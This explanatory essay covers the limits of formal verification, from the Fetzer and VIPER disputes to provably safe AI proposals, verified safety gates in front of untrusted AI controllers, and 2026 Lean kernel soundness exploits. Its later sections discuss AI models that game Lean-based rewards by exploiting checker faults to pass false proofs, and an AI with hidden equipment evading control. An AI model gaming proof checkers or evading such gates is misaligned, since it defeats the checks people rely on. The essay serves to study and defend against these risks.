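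Hoare qualified his claim with the words "in any given environment", which the logician Jon Barwise left out when he quoted the sentence in his account of the dispute. After a reader pointed this out, Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Hoare's claim is reasonable if the word means the mathematical description, but false if it means the physical surroundings.

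The best reply to Fetzer concerns the small parts of a computer, such as an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) reports that three of Fetzer's critics conceded that a physical gate doesn't always match the mathematical function, but thought the difference too small to matter. If that difference ruled out useful proofs about computers, it would rule out physics as well. Barwise agrees that program verification has the same limits as any applied mathematics. He is much less hopeful about modeling the computer's surroundings, because the model may have to include users' beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse.

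Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later made a similar point about software's surroundings. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that no complex physical system has a complete discrete mathematical model.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the objection works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4 still test the code they assume to be right, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what they intended. But testing can miss failures that have rare triggers. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. He thinks the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in the verified code itself.

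Fetzer was right that no proof makes a physical event certain, and chips that silently corrupt data are an example. Engineers can measure how often a chip departs from its formal model and keep that rate low, but this is much harder to do for a model of a street or a hospital.

### What the VIPER proofs covered

The dispute soon had a commercial example in VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence designed for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a fault could kill people. Its designers kept it simple so that others could verify it, and described it at several levels of detail. Cohn (1987), in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, used a theorem prover to show that the top two levels were equivalent. Advertising then offered customers "a proof that the chip conforms" to its formal specification.

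In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn objected to this use of her work. The table gives the state of the evidence when she wrote.

| Level | What it describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top specification | The effect of each instruction on memory and visible registers | The standard for the other levels |
| Major state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Formal proof that it matches the top specification |
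| Block model | Units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit | Behaviour derived formally, but comparison with the top specification unfinished |
| Gate-level design | The logic circuits | Checked by a special simulation method, with no formal proof |

A chip that added wrongly could still have passed the completed proof, because both of the top levels contain the same expression for the arithmetic unit and the proof did not depend on what the unit does. The proof about the sigmoid routine likewise used no facts about the exponential. The top specification also omits what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against it could find a fault in the reset behavior.

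Cohn found errors in the top specification and the major state model, but the finished chips didn't appear to have them. The manufacturer seems to have worked from different documents, so an error in either the verified models or the chips need not have appeared in the other. Cohn also introduced an error herself. The designers had supplied part of the block model as a diagram, and she swapped the names of two lines when she translated it into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and noticed the error only later, by chance.

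A second advertisement claimed that the designers had proved the gate-level design, but Cohn pointed out that, as far as she knew, nobody had. In 1989 the designers repeated the gate-level check with a better tool, which confirmed most of a newer version. Nobody completed the upper-level proof, and the meaning of the computer's arithmetic was among the questions left open. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw the controversy as a "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'".

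Cohn wanted anyone claiming verification to state which levels it covers and what it assumes. She also guessed that correctness of the abstract design contributed relatively little to the safety of a real system, compared with its mechanical parts, staff training and how well the staff communicate.

### Proof as a limit on powerful AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for a different reason. They expect AI systems to be cleverer than any human guard, and want a safeguard that cleverness can't defeat. *Provably safe systems* argues that mathematical proof is such a safeguard, since even the most intelligent system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a simple, cheap machine can check it. People could therefore accept a program from an AI system they don't trust if the program comes with a proof that it meets their specification.

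In the 1990s, George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical devices with "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it lets a device act. In their example, terrorists want to design a virus with an AI system and spread it with drones. The design program would not produce anything without a proof that it was safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without a proof of safety. Computer chips would not run uncertified AI programs.

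This argument is strong within mathematics. No amount of intelligence will get a working checker to accept a proof of a false statement. But an attacker can look for a way past a lock that the theorem about it doesn't cover, just as the moon set off the alarm at Thule without contradicting the system's model. *Provably safe systems* describes breaking a contract as "provably physically impossible", which is true only if the hardware and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes.

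Some of the assumptions are mathematical. Provable contracts may rely on digital signatures, and most modern cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. Omohundro acknowledges this and favours methods whose security doesn't depend on how much computing an attacker can do.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also report that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that the system accepted only the valid code would have remained correct throughout those years, even though anyone who guessed the code could have used it.

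### What a guarantee is conditional on

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme requires a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The braking unit with weights 2 and −1 can serve as an example. It brakes when an obstacle is less than two seconds away, so at a speed of v metres per second the brakes come on when the distance falls to 2v metres. Take the following world model:

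- The obstacle stands still, and the sensors detect it before it is two seconds away.
- The brakes act at once, slow the car by at least b metres per second every second, and stay on until it stops.

The specification is that the car must not drive into the obstacle. According to the world model, the car needs at most v²/(2b) metres to stop. It therefore meets the specification if

v²/(2b) ≤ 2v, which means v ≤ 4b.

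On a dry road b might be 8, so the proof covers every speed up to 32 metres per second, or about 115 kilometres per hour. On ice b might be 1. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then needs 200 metres to stop, but it starts braking only 40 metres from the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is false. The proof also omits any delay in the brakes. If they take half a second to act, the limit on a dry road falls from 32 to 24 metres per second.

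Engineers can guard against an inaccurate world model by proving the property for a range of models. If b may lie anywhere between 1 and 8, the guarantee also covers ice, but only up to 4 metres per second, a jogging pace. A wider range is more likely to include the real world, but it leaves fewer useful actions that engineers can prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees in the form of probabilities. Let M be the event that the world model's assumptions hold. Then

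P(harm) ≤ P(harm if M holds) + P(M fails).

Suppose a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the assumptions fail. The total bound is then about one in a thousand, and a better proof would hardly change it. The second term has to be estimated from evidence about the world. If engineers run n independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a bound of one in a billion, they would need about three billion trials without a failure. Omohundro adds that such figures apply only if the test conditions resemble those of actual use.

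### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's answers

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a list of objections to such plans, and Omohundro answered them in the online debate that followed. Dickson's main claim is that nobody will get strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

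One of his reasons is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replied that, except in extremes such as black holes, known physics predicts the result of every experiment to high accuracy. Another participant doubted that this helps, because nobody can calculate from the basic laws how everyday materials behave. Engineers fill the gaps with measurements and build in generous safety margins. A third participant defended Omohundro's view of physics at length, but said he probably agreed that formal verification faces this problem.

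Omohundro's better argument is about bridges. The world has about five million of them, and they rarely fail. Engineers don't derive them from particle physics, but use design rules, tables of material properties and a good idea of when the rules apply. Omohundro wants to write such rules in Lean, so that a computer could check a proof that a given design follows them. That would be useful and looks feasible, but the proof would show only that the design follows the rules. The evidence that the rules keep bridges standing would still come from experience. Omohundro mentions the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship struck one of its piers, killing six people. He asks whether its designers in the 1970s could have foreseen such a collision. If their rules did not cover one, proving that the design followed them would not have prevented the collapse.

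Dickson's strongest objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. His example is deciding whether a DNA or RNA sequence could harm people. Engineers could prove, without modelling any biology, that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list, though the list would exclude new medicines until someone had tested them. But the requirement in *Provably safe systems* is "safe for humans", which covers every indirect effect on the body, and nobody has a model from which to prove that.

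A further objection is that nobody has enough data about the starting state of the world to calculate what will happen next. Omohundro answers that a proof doesn't have to predict events in detail. His example is a weight on a spring. If m is its mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from rest and v the speed, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The second term can't exceed E, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). An upper limit on the starting energy is therefore enough to limit the motion for ever. Aircraft and robots have useful quantities of this kind, and the verified drone controller relied on one. Nobody knows of a similar quantity for a conversation or an economy. Even for the spring, the proof assumes that nothing pushes the weight from outside.

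An attacker can deliberately look for and trigger rare failures of the world model, so a failure probability measured in ordinary use no longer applies. Omohundro accepts that every security claim holds only against a stated class of attackers. For the most important devices, he wants proofs against any attacker that obeys the laws of physics, with sensors that erase the secret keys if anyone tampers with the hardware. Such a proof would need a model of every way to tamper. For example, he mentions that repeatedly reading some rows in many memory chips can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect that ordinary chip verification misses.

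A different participant asked how anyone could prove that a program does no harm elsewhere, for example by sending harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe every system on the internet, including its bugs. Omohundro would instead protect the database by proving that no request can make it misbehave. This proof is feasible, while proving the program harmless everywhere is impossible, but the approach works only for systems that people have rebuilt. He concedes that an AI system with its own hidden equipment could be a huge problem, and that the years before the new infrastructure is ready would be the most dangerous.

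Dickson's last objection is that he expects AI to become a great help with formal verification only when it is too late. Omohundro calls this the biggest challenge, and expects society to rebuild its systems only after large attacks have begun. Recent gains on Lean tasks favour Omohundro on the narrower question of writing proofs. But they don't supply the missing biological knowledge, and replacing the world's power-grid controllers takes years however quickly AI writes the proofs.

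Critics sometimes add that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and that the same is true of most other questions about what programs do. Omohundro makes the good point that engineers don't need a method for every program, because they can design programs whose properties are easy to prove and reject the rest. The theoretical limit therefore rules out a universal test for safety, but not a proof about a particular system. It also has no bearing on whether the world model is accurate.

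### A verified gate between the model and the world

A small verified program can check each action an unverified AI model proposes before it reaches the brakes, motors or valves the model controls. The program replaces any action that it can't show to be safe.

Suppose a large neural network drives the car and proposes a change of speed every second. With brakes that slow the car by at least 8 metres per second every second, a car at speed v can stop within v²/16 metres. The gate works out the speed and the distance to the obstacle one second ahead, and accepts the proposal only if

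distance ≥ v²/16.

The gate accepts the network's proposed speed only if the car could still stop before the obstacle after a second of accelerating to it. Otherwise the gate brakes. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 60 metres ahead, and the network proposes speeding up to 22 metres per second. After one second, the obstacle would be 39 metres away and the car would need 30.25 metres to stop, so the gate accepts. The network then proposes 24 metres per second. After another second, the obstacle would be 16 metres away and the car would need 36 metres to stop, so the gate brakes instead, and the car stops 8.75 metres short of the obstacle.

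The proof is by induction. If the car can stop in time now, it will still be able to one second later, whether it follows an accepted proposal or brakes. So if it starts in a safe position, it never reaches the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, has been tampered with, or proposes the actions most likely to crash the car.

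Verified arithmetic is useful here because the gate is small enough for a proof to cover every rounding. Suppose the gate computes in bfloat16, and the car is travelling at 21 metres per second, 27.5 metres from an obstacle. The gate squares 21 to get 441, which bfloat16 rounds to 440, then divides by 16 to get exactly 27.5 and calculates that the car can stop. The true stopping distance is 27.5625 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at 1 metre per second. If the gate always rounds the stopping distance up, a proof of correct rounding becomes part of a proof that the car stops in time.

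The guarantee still depends on the world model, and the gate adds three conditions. Every route from the network to the wheels must pass through the gate, there must be a safe action to fall back on, and the gate must have reliable measurements. A car can usually stop safely, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight, and switching off a ventilator would endanger the patient. If a second neural network estimates distance from camera images and misses a pedestrian, the gate will allow a fatal speed. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by measuring distance with radar, though radar can also be wrong, as it was at Thule.

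Proof-carrying code makes gates more flexible. The AI system supplies a proof that its action is safe, and the gate checks the proof instead of calculating whether the action is safe. The system can then propose a complicated plan that a simple formula would have rejected. People and AI systems would need to agree only on the specification, and people could replace the AI system with a newer one without changing the gate. One participant in the debate thought that a company bound by such a rule would fall hopelessly behind its competitors, because so few useful actions would come with a proof. That seems likely for a general assistant, but much less likely for a drone that only has to stay out of an airport's airspace.

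The British public research agency ARIA launched a £59 million programme to pursue this idea, called Safeguarded AI, under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan was to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper" for other AI systems. ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025, so that plan may no longer describe what the agency funds.

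A gate works best where harm depends on a few quantities that instruments can measure, such as distance, temperature or dose. A chatbot's output is text, and its effects depend on who reads it. Engineers can still put a gate in front of whatever the chatbot controls, as LEANGUARD does. Such a gate could stop the chatbot from sending a customer record, but not from persuading an employee to read it out over the phone.

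## Examining the proof checker and what the proof takes on trust

Every proof about a divider, a classifier or a braking gate is only as reliable as the software that checked it. Proof assistants reduce the risk of accepting a faulty proof by leaving the final check to one small part of the software, the kernel.

The idea comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, its kernel had a data type for theorems, and only the rules of logic could create a value of that type. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "if A, then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write any search program on top of such a kernel. If the program has a bug, it may fail to find a proof, but it can't create a theorem that the rules don't allow. HOL Light and Isabelle still work this way.

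Lean instead stores the complete proof, which its kernel then checks. Every statement in Lean is a type, and a proof of that statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that the types fit together, much as Haynes's compiler checks that nobody adds metres to seconds. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI model wrote the proof.

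A single fault in the kernel can undo all of this, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a fault lets someone prove 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 1,000 gives 0 = 1,000, so a dose of 1,000 milligrams equals a dose of zero and is within any limit. Logicians call a proved contradiction a proof of False. Nearly all the major proof assistants, including Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, have had such a fault in an earlier version.

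### From a theorem to a running program

Believing a theorem about a program requires trust in the kernel and its logic. Relying on the program when it runs also requires trust in the compiler, the chip and the runtime, which is the supporting code that manages memory and files. The kernel is a program too, so relying on it requires the same trust. Lean's official kernel is written in C++ and uses Lean's runtime, so a fault in the runtime or the C++ compiler could make the kernel accept a false proof.

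*Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) describes how far people have shrunk this list. Milawa is a theorem prover whose kernel has about 2,000 lines of Lisp. It runs on a Lisp system of about 7,000 processor instructions. Proofs connect the meaning of the logic to its rules, the rules to the Lisp code, and the Lisp code to the instructions. Users therefore don't have to trust a compiler or a runtime, but they still have to trust a description of the processor, which a defective chip may not match.

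Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. So a proof in Lean could show that a kernel follows Lean's rules, but not that the rules are free of contradictions.

### A verified program under attack

In April 2026, a programmer tested how much protection a verified program gets from its proofs. The results are in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The program was lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written it and proved, among other things, that

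decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level. In a later version of the theorem, which Lean presented in a talk, the caller sets the size limit.

The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead Claude, the model doing the testing, to give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many distorted inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 attack files based on past faults in zlib. The fuzzers ran the software 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code, but the test exposed two bugs elsewhere.

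The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, a sum it calculates in 64 bits. Sums above 2⁶⁴ − 1 wrap around to zero, so the largest possible n gives 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and wrote past the end. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and therefore many programs besides lean-zip.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of archive files. When a header gave an absurdly large size, the code tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, and crashed. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part.

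The result is good evidence that verified Lean code is hard to break. It is weaker evidence about the theorem, because the tools looked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output, and Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. Claude credited the type system. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

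Two older studies found the same pattern. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs, and reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct in Rocq. As kirancodes.me notes, Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They found none in the verified protocols, and most of the 16 arose where verified code met unverified code.

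Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both accounts can be accurate if the vulnerabilities are in parts of the libraries that the proofs don't cover, but a customer who hears only that a library is "verified" won't know which parts those are.

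### Unproved arithmetic inside the proof checker

The kernel also has to calculate, and most proof assistants can't afford to do so strictly by the rules. Lean defines addition of whole numbers by two equations:

m + 0 = m and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1.

Working out 2 + 3 this way takes three steps, one for each unit of the second number. Adding 2⁵³, a typical size in proofs about 64-bit floating point, would take nine quadrillion steps. The kernel therefore uses ordinary fast code for such sums. In reply to Mr Proof's (2025) question to Lean's users, *Way to turn off integer optimisations?*, one user listed 15 operations that the kernel speeds up, including addition, multiplication, division and comparison. For large numbers, the kernel usually uses GMP, a popular arithmetic library written in C and assembly language.

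So a proof about an adder may depend on an unproved adder in the proof checker. Another user asked whether "GMP is correct" is in effect an axiom of Lean. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, answered that a fault in GMP might allow a proof of False in the official kernel, but that a kernel with different arithmetic could still detect it.

An early version of Lean 4 had a fault of this kind. Lean defines x mod 0, the remainder after dividing by zero, as x, so 1 mod 0 is 1. But the fast C routine returned 0. In January 2021, users found that the kernel therefore accepted both 1 mod 0 = 1 and 1 mod 0 = 0, which together give 1 = 0. Division by zero is a matter of convention, so returning 0 might have been harmless in another program, but here it contradicted Lean's definition.

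The number handling failed again in January 2026, in a different way. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, bypassed Lean's usual safeguards to give the kernel an object that was labelled as a whole number but wasn't a valid one. The fast comparison code gave contradictory results for this object, which made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Two tools for rechecking proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof, but Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for checking proofs from strangers, rejected it. Comparator writes a proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the bad object into an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked.

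SafeVerify's maintainer fixed the tool within six hours but thought the kernel was also at fault, since a kernel that does its own fast arithmetic should do it robustly. Böving called the numbers a red herring. He argued that the kernel has to assume that objects in memory are well formed, and an attacker who can break that assumption doesn't need numbers. He suspects that Rocq's kernel has the same weakness. His argument explains why the developers put their effort into Comparator, but it also means that the kernel's approval alone is not enough to trust a proof from an untrusted source.

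GMP has had faults of its own. According to *A Why3 proof of GMP algorithms*, a random input has only a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of reaching some parts of its code, so testing is as hopeless there as it was for the Pentium's divider. In *Overflow in mpz_cmp*, Melquiond (2020) reported a fault in GMP's comparison function that his team noticed while verifying it. He added that they had verified their own translation of the code, not the C and assembly code that runs.

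In August 2026, the Lean developers acted on this risk. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns that versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results. Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2, but Lean now requires 6.3.0 or newer. The kernel also rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes, or about 320 million decimal digits, unless the user raises the limit. This limit keeps the kernel's calculations within a range where people have used GMP heavily.

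The same release fixed a bug in the 32-bit counter that Lean's runtime keeps to track how many places use each object, so that it can free the object's memory when none do. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could overflow this counter, corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of False.

Verified adders would not have prevented this fault or the one that the lean-zip test exposed. A 32-bit or 64-bit adder is supposed to start again from zero when a sum gets too large, and the processors did that. The programmers had written code that would be correct only if numbers had no size limit.

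### The kernel faults of summer 2026

People found other faults over the summer, most of them with the help of AI models. These faults concern the logical rules rather than arithmetic, and someone has to deliberately construct an unusual input to trigger them. This usually takes a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean while Lean reads a file and can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

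The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first bug, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to check that certain definitions contained no undefined variables. A metaprogram could exploit this only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to subvert the checking already existed.

The second fault attracted far more attention. The Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. It is still open after almost a century. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with AI assistance, that the Lean kernel accepted.

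The disproof relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled nested types. A family tree, for example, is a nested type because each person in it has a list of smaller family trees. To process a nested type, the kernel creates a simpler helper type. Any argument that the original type didn't use disappeared from the helper type, so the kernel never checked it, and a metaprogram could hide something invalid there. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

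The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the hidden argument, but an unrelated bug let it through. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, so only people with an old version were exposed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the fault, unlike the one of July 22, also worked against Comparator.

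Daniel Selsam, the first author of the Certigrad paper, now works at OpenAI. He used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, and reported them. One used the counter overflow, and the other two used faults in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes all three. The table compares the faults.

| What failed | Fixed in Lean version | Effect on other checkers |
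|---|---|---|
| Some definitions could contain undefined variables | 4.32.1, 22 July | Comparator not affected |
| An unused argument of a nested type escaped checking | 4.32.2, 28 July | Comparator affected; current nanoda rejects the proof; lean4lean has the same fault |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier questions | 4.33.1, 21 August | Nanoda rejects both known false proofs |
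| The test for whether something is a statement could give a wrong answer | 4.33.1, 21 August | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean is believed to be free of the fault |
| A counter in the runtime could overflow | 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime not affected |

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. Lean is currently the most attractive target because AI companies use it so heavily.

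### Differences between the logic and the compiled code

Trail of Bits, a security company, found a contradiction that did not involve the kernel. Lean offers a shortcut for long calculations called native evaluation. It compiles the calculation, runs it on the processor and adds the result to the proof as an axiom, so the kernel never checks that result. The shortcut is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the logical definition.

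Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case where Lean's compiled code disagreed with the logical definition of a function that cuts out part of a text. When the function was asked for a position far beyond the end, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Combining the two results gives a contradiction, from which the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem. It found the problem while trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem in about three hours. They took five days to remove the disagreement, and version 4.34.0 of September 2026 includes that correction.

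Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem shows reliance on the compiler but not a fault in the kernel. For this theorem, the list would have included an extra axiom from native evaluation. The list for Hanson's false proof in January showed only a standard axiom. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*, a vulnerability record that matches the nested-type fault, describes a proof of False with no axioms.

Floating point raises the same issue. Until recently, Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers had no logical definition, which is why TorchLean had to supply its own. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), they now have one, and the kernel can prove that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3. This helps anyone who wants to prove things about numerical programs, but compiled programs still use the processor's own operations. The developers compared these operations with the new definition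 on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard collection of tests, so the evidence that the two agree comes from testing rather than proof.

### How much the defences help

The Lean developers have a reasonable defence. They fixed the most serious faults within hours or days and published what had gone wrong. None of the summer's faults in the table is likely to make the kernel accept an honest mathematician's mistaken proof, because triggering them takes a deliberate construction. For someone who checks only their own work, the kernel remains far more reliable than a human referee.

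An AI model that gets a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof may find a fault in the kernel more easily than a proof of a hard theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones, and recommends Comparator for high-risk cases.

With Comparator, the customer writes the theorem in a file that the author of the proof can't change. The tool then builds the proof in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage a malicious program can do. It exports the result in a simple format that contains no runnable code, and has the kernel check it outside the sandbox. It also checks that the proof is of the customer's theorem and uses only permitted axioms. The customer still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, Comparator's own code and their own statement of the theorem.

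A second kernel catches many faults in the first. Comparator can run nanoda as a second kernel, but this option is off in the example settings on Reservoir. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, lists many kernels, written in languages as varied as Java, Python and Fortran. Running a second kernel adds little time. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes to check the whole of Mathlib, and nanoda took 16.0 minutes.

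Checking a proof with two kernels helps only to the extent that their faults differ. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, is adapted directly from the official one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share some bugs, and lean4lean did have the same nested-type fault. It also uses the same fast routines for large numbers. Nanoda has its own code and a different arithmetic library, yet the table includes a false proof that it accepted too. Nanoda's old bug also shows that an attacker can combine faults in two kernels. The chance that two kernels fail on the same proof is therefore higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

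A kernel that was itself proved correct would be better still. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents lean4lean as a step towards this, and argues that testing is a poor way to find soundness bugs because they tend to be errors the developer never thought of. People are still working on the proof, and nested types are among the last parts left to formalize. An attempt to verify that part should fail at the missing check. HOL Light, whose logic is simpler, already has a verified version called Candle. Kumar, who helped write Candle, published his false disproof to help launch a company that uses it.

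### A bet on an undetected false proof

Two specialists disagree about whether Lean's users would catch an AI model that cheats, and they have bet $256 on it, with the winner choosing a charity. Max, who has worked on formal methods and security for about eight years, wins if someone publishes an AI-written false proof that passes Comparator within a year. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also discuss the proof on Lean's public forum and take at least 48 hours to discover what is wrong. Either a fault in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem's statement counts.

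Max expects companies to train models heavily on Lean proofs because a machine can score them, and he thinks such training consistently produces models that cheat. He suspects this cheating may have happened already, since outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's models found the kernel faults on request or while trying to earn a reward. He has also learned from his experience in security that attackers find routes nobody considered.

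Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more faults and more cheating, but he thinks the community would notice quickly. Lean lets people inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually shows up in another view. For example, if someone writes out the invalid definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The commands an attacker needs are also unusual and easy to search for. His main worry is a small trick inside an enormous proof. Such proofs now exist. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

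The Collatz case favours Thomas, because reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the disproof was a cheat. But the problem is famous, so experts looked at the disproof at once. A proof that a supplier's dose limiter or braking gate is safe would rarely get such attention, so Thomas could win the bet while false proofs about ordinary products go unnoticed.

### What to ask a supplier

A buyer who receives a machine-checked proof can start with the list of axioms it depends on. In Lean, a single command prints this list, and most theorems need at most three standard axioms: propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. An axiom called sorryAx means part of the proof is missing. Lean.trustCompiler, or an axiom with native_decide in its name, means the proof relies on compiled code that the kernel didn't check.

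The buyer should also ask which version of the proof assistant accepted the proof, and have a current version check it again. A proof that Lean accepted in June 2026 may be valid, but Lean's kernel at that time had several faults that people have since learned to exploit.

A second checker should be up to date and have its own code and its own arithmetic. If an AI model wrote the proof, the buyer should supply the statement of the theorem and use Comparator with the second kernel switched on.

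Finally, the supplier should list every component that the proof assumes to be correct, such as parsers, the compiler, the runtime, arithmetic libraries and routines for graphics chips, and say how each was tested. For lean-zip, this list would have included the archive parser and Lean's runtime, where the fuzzers found both bugs.
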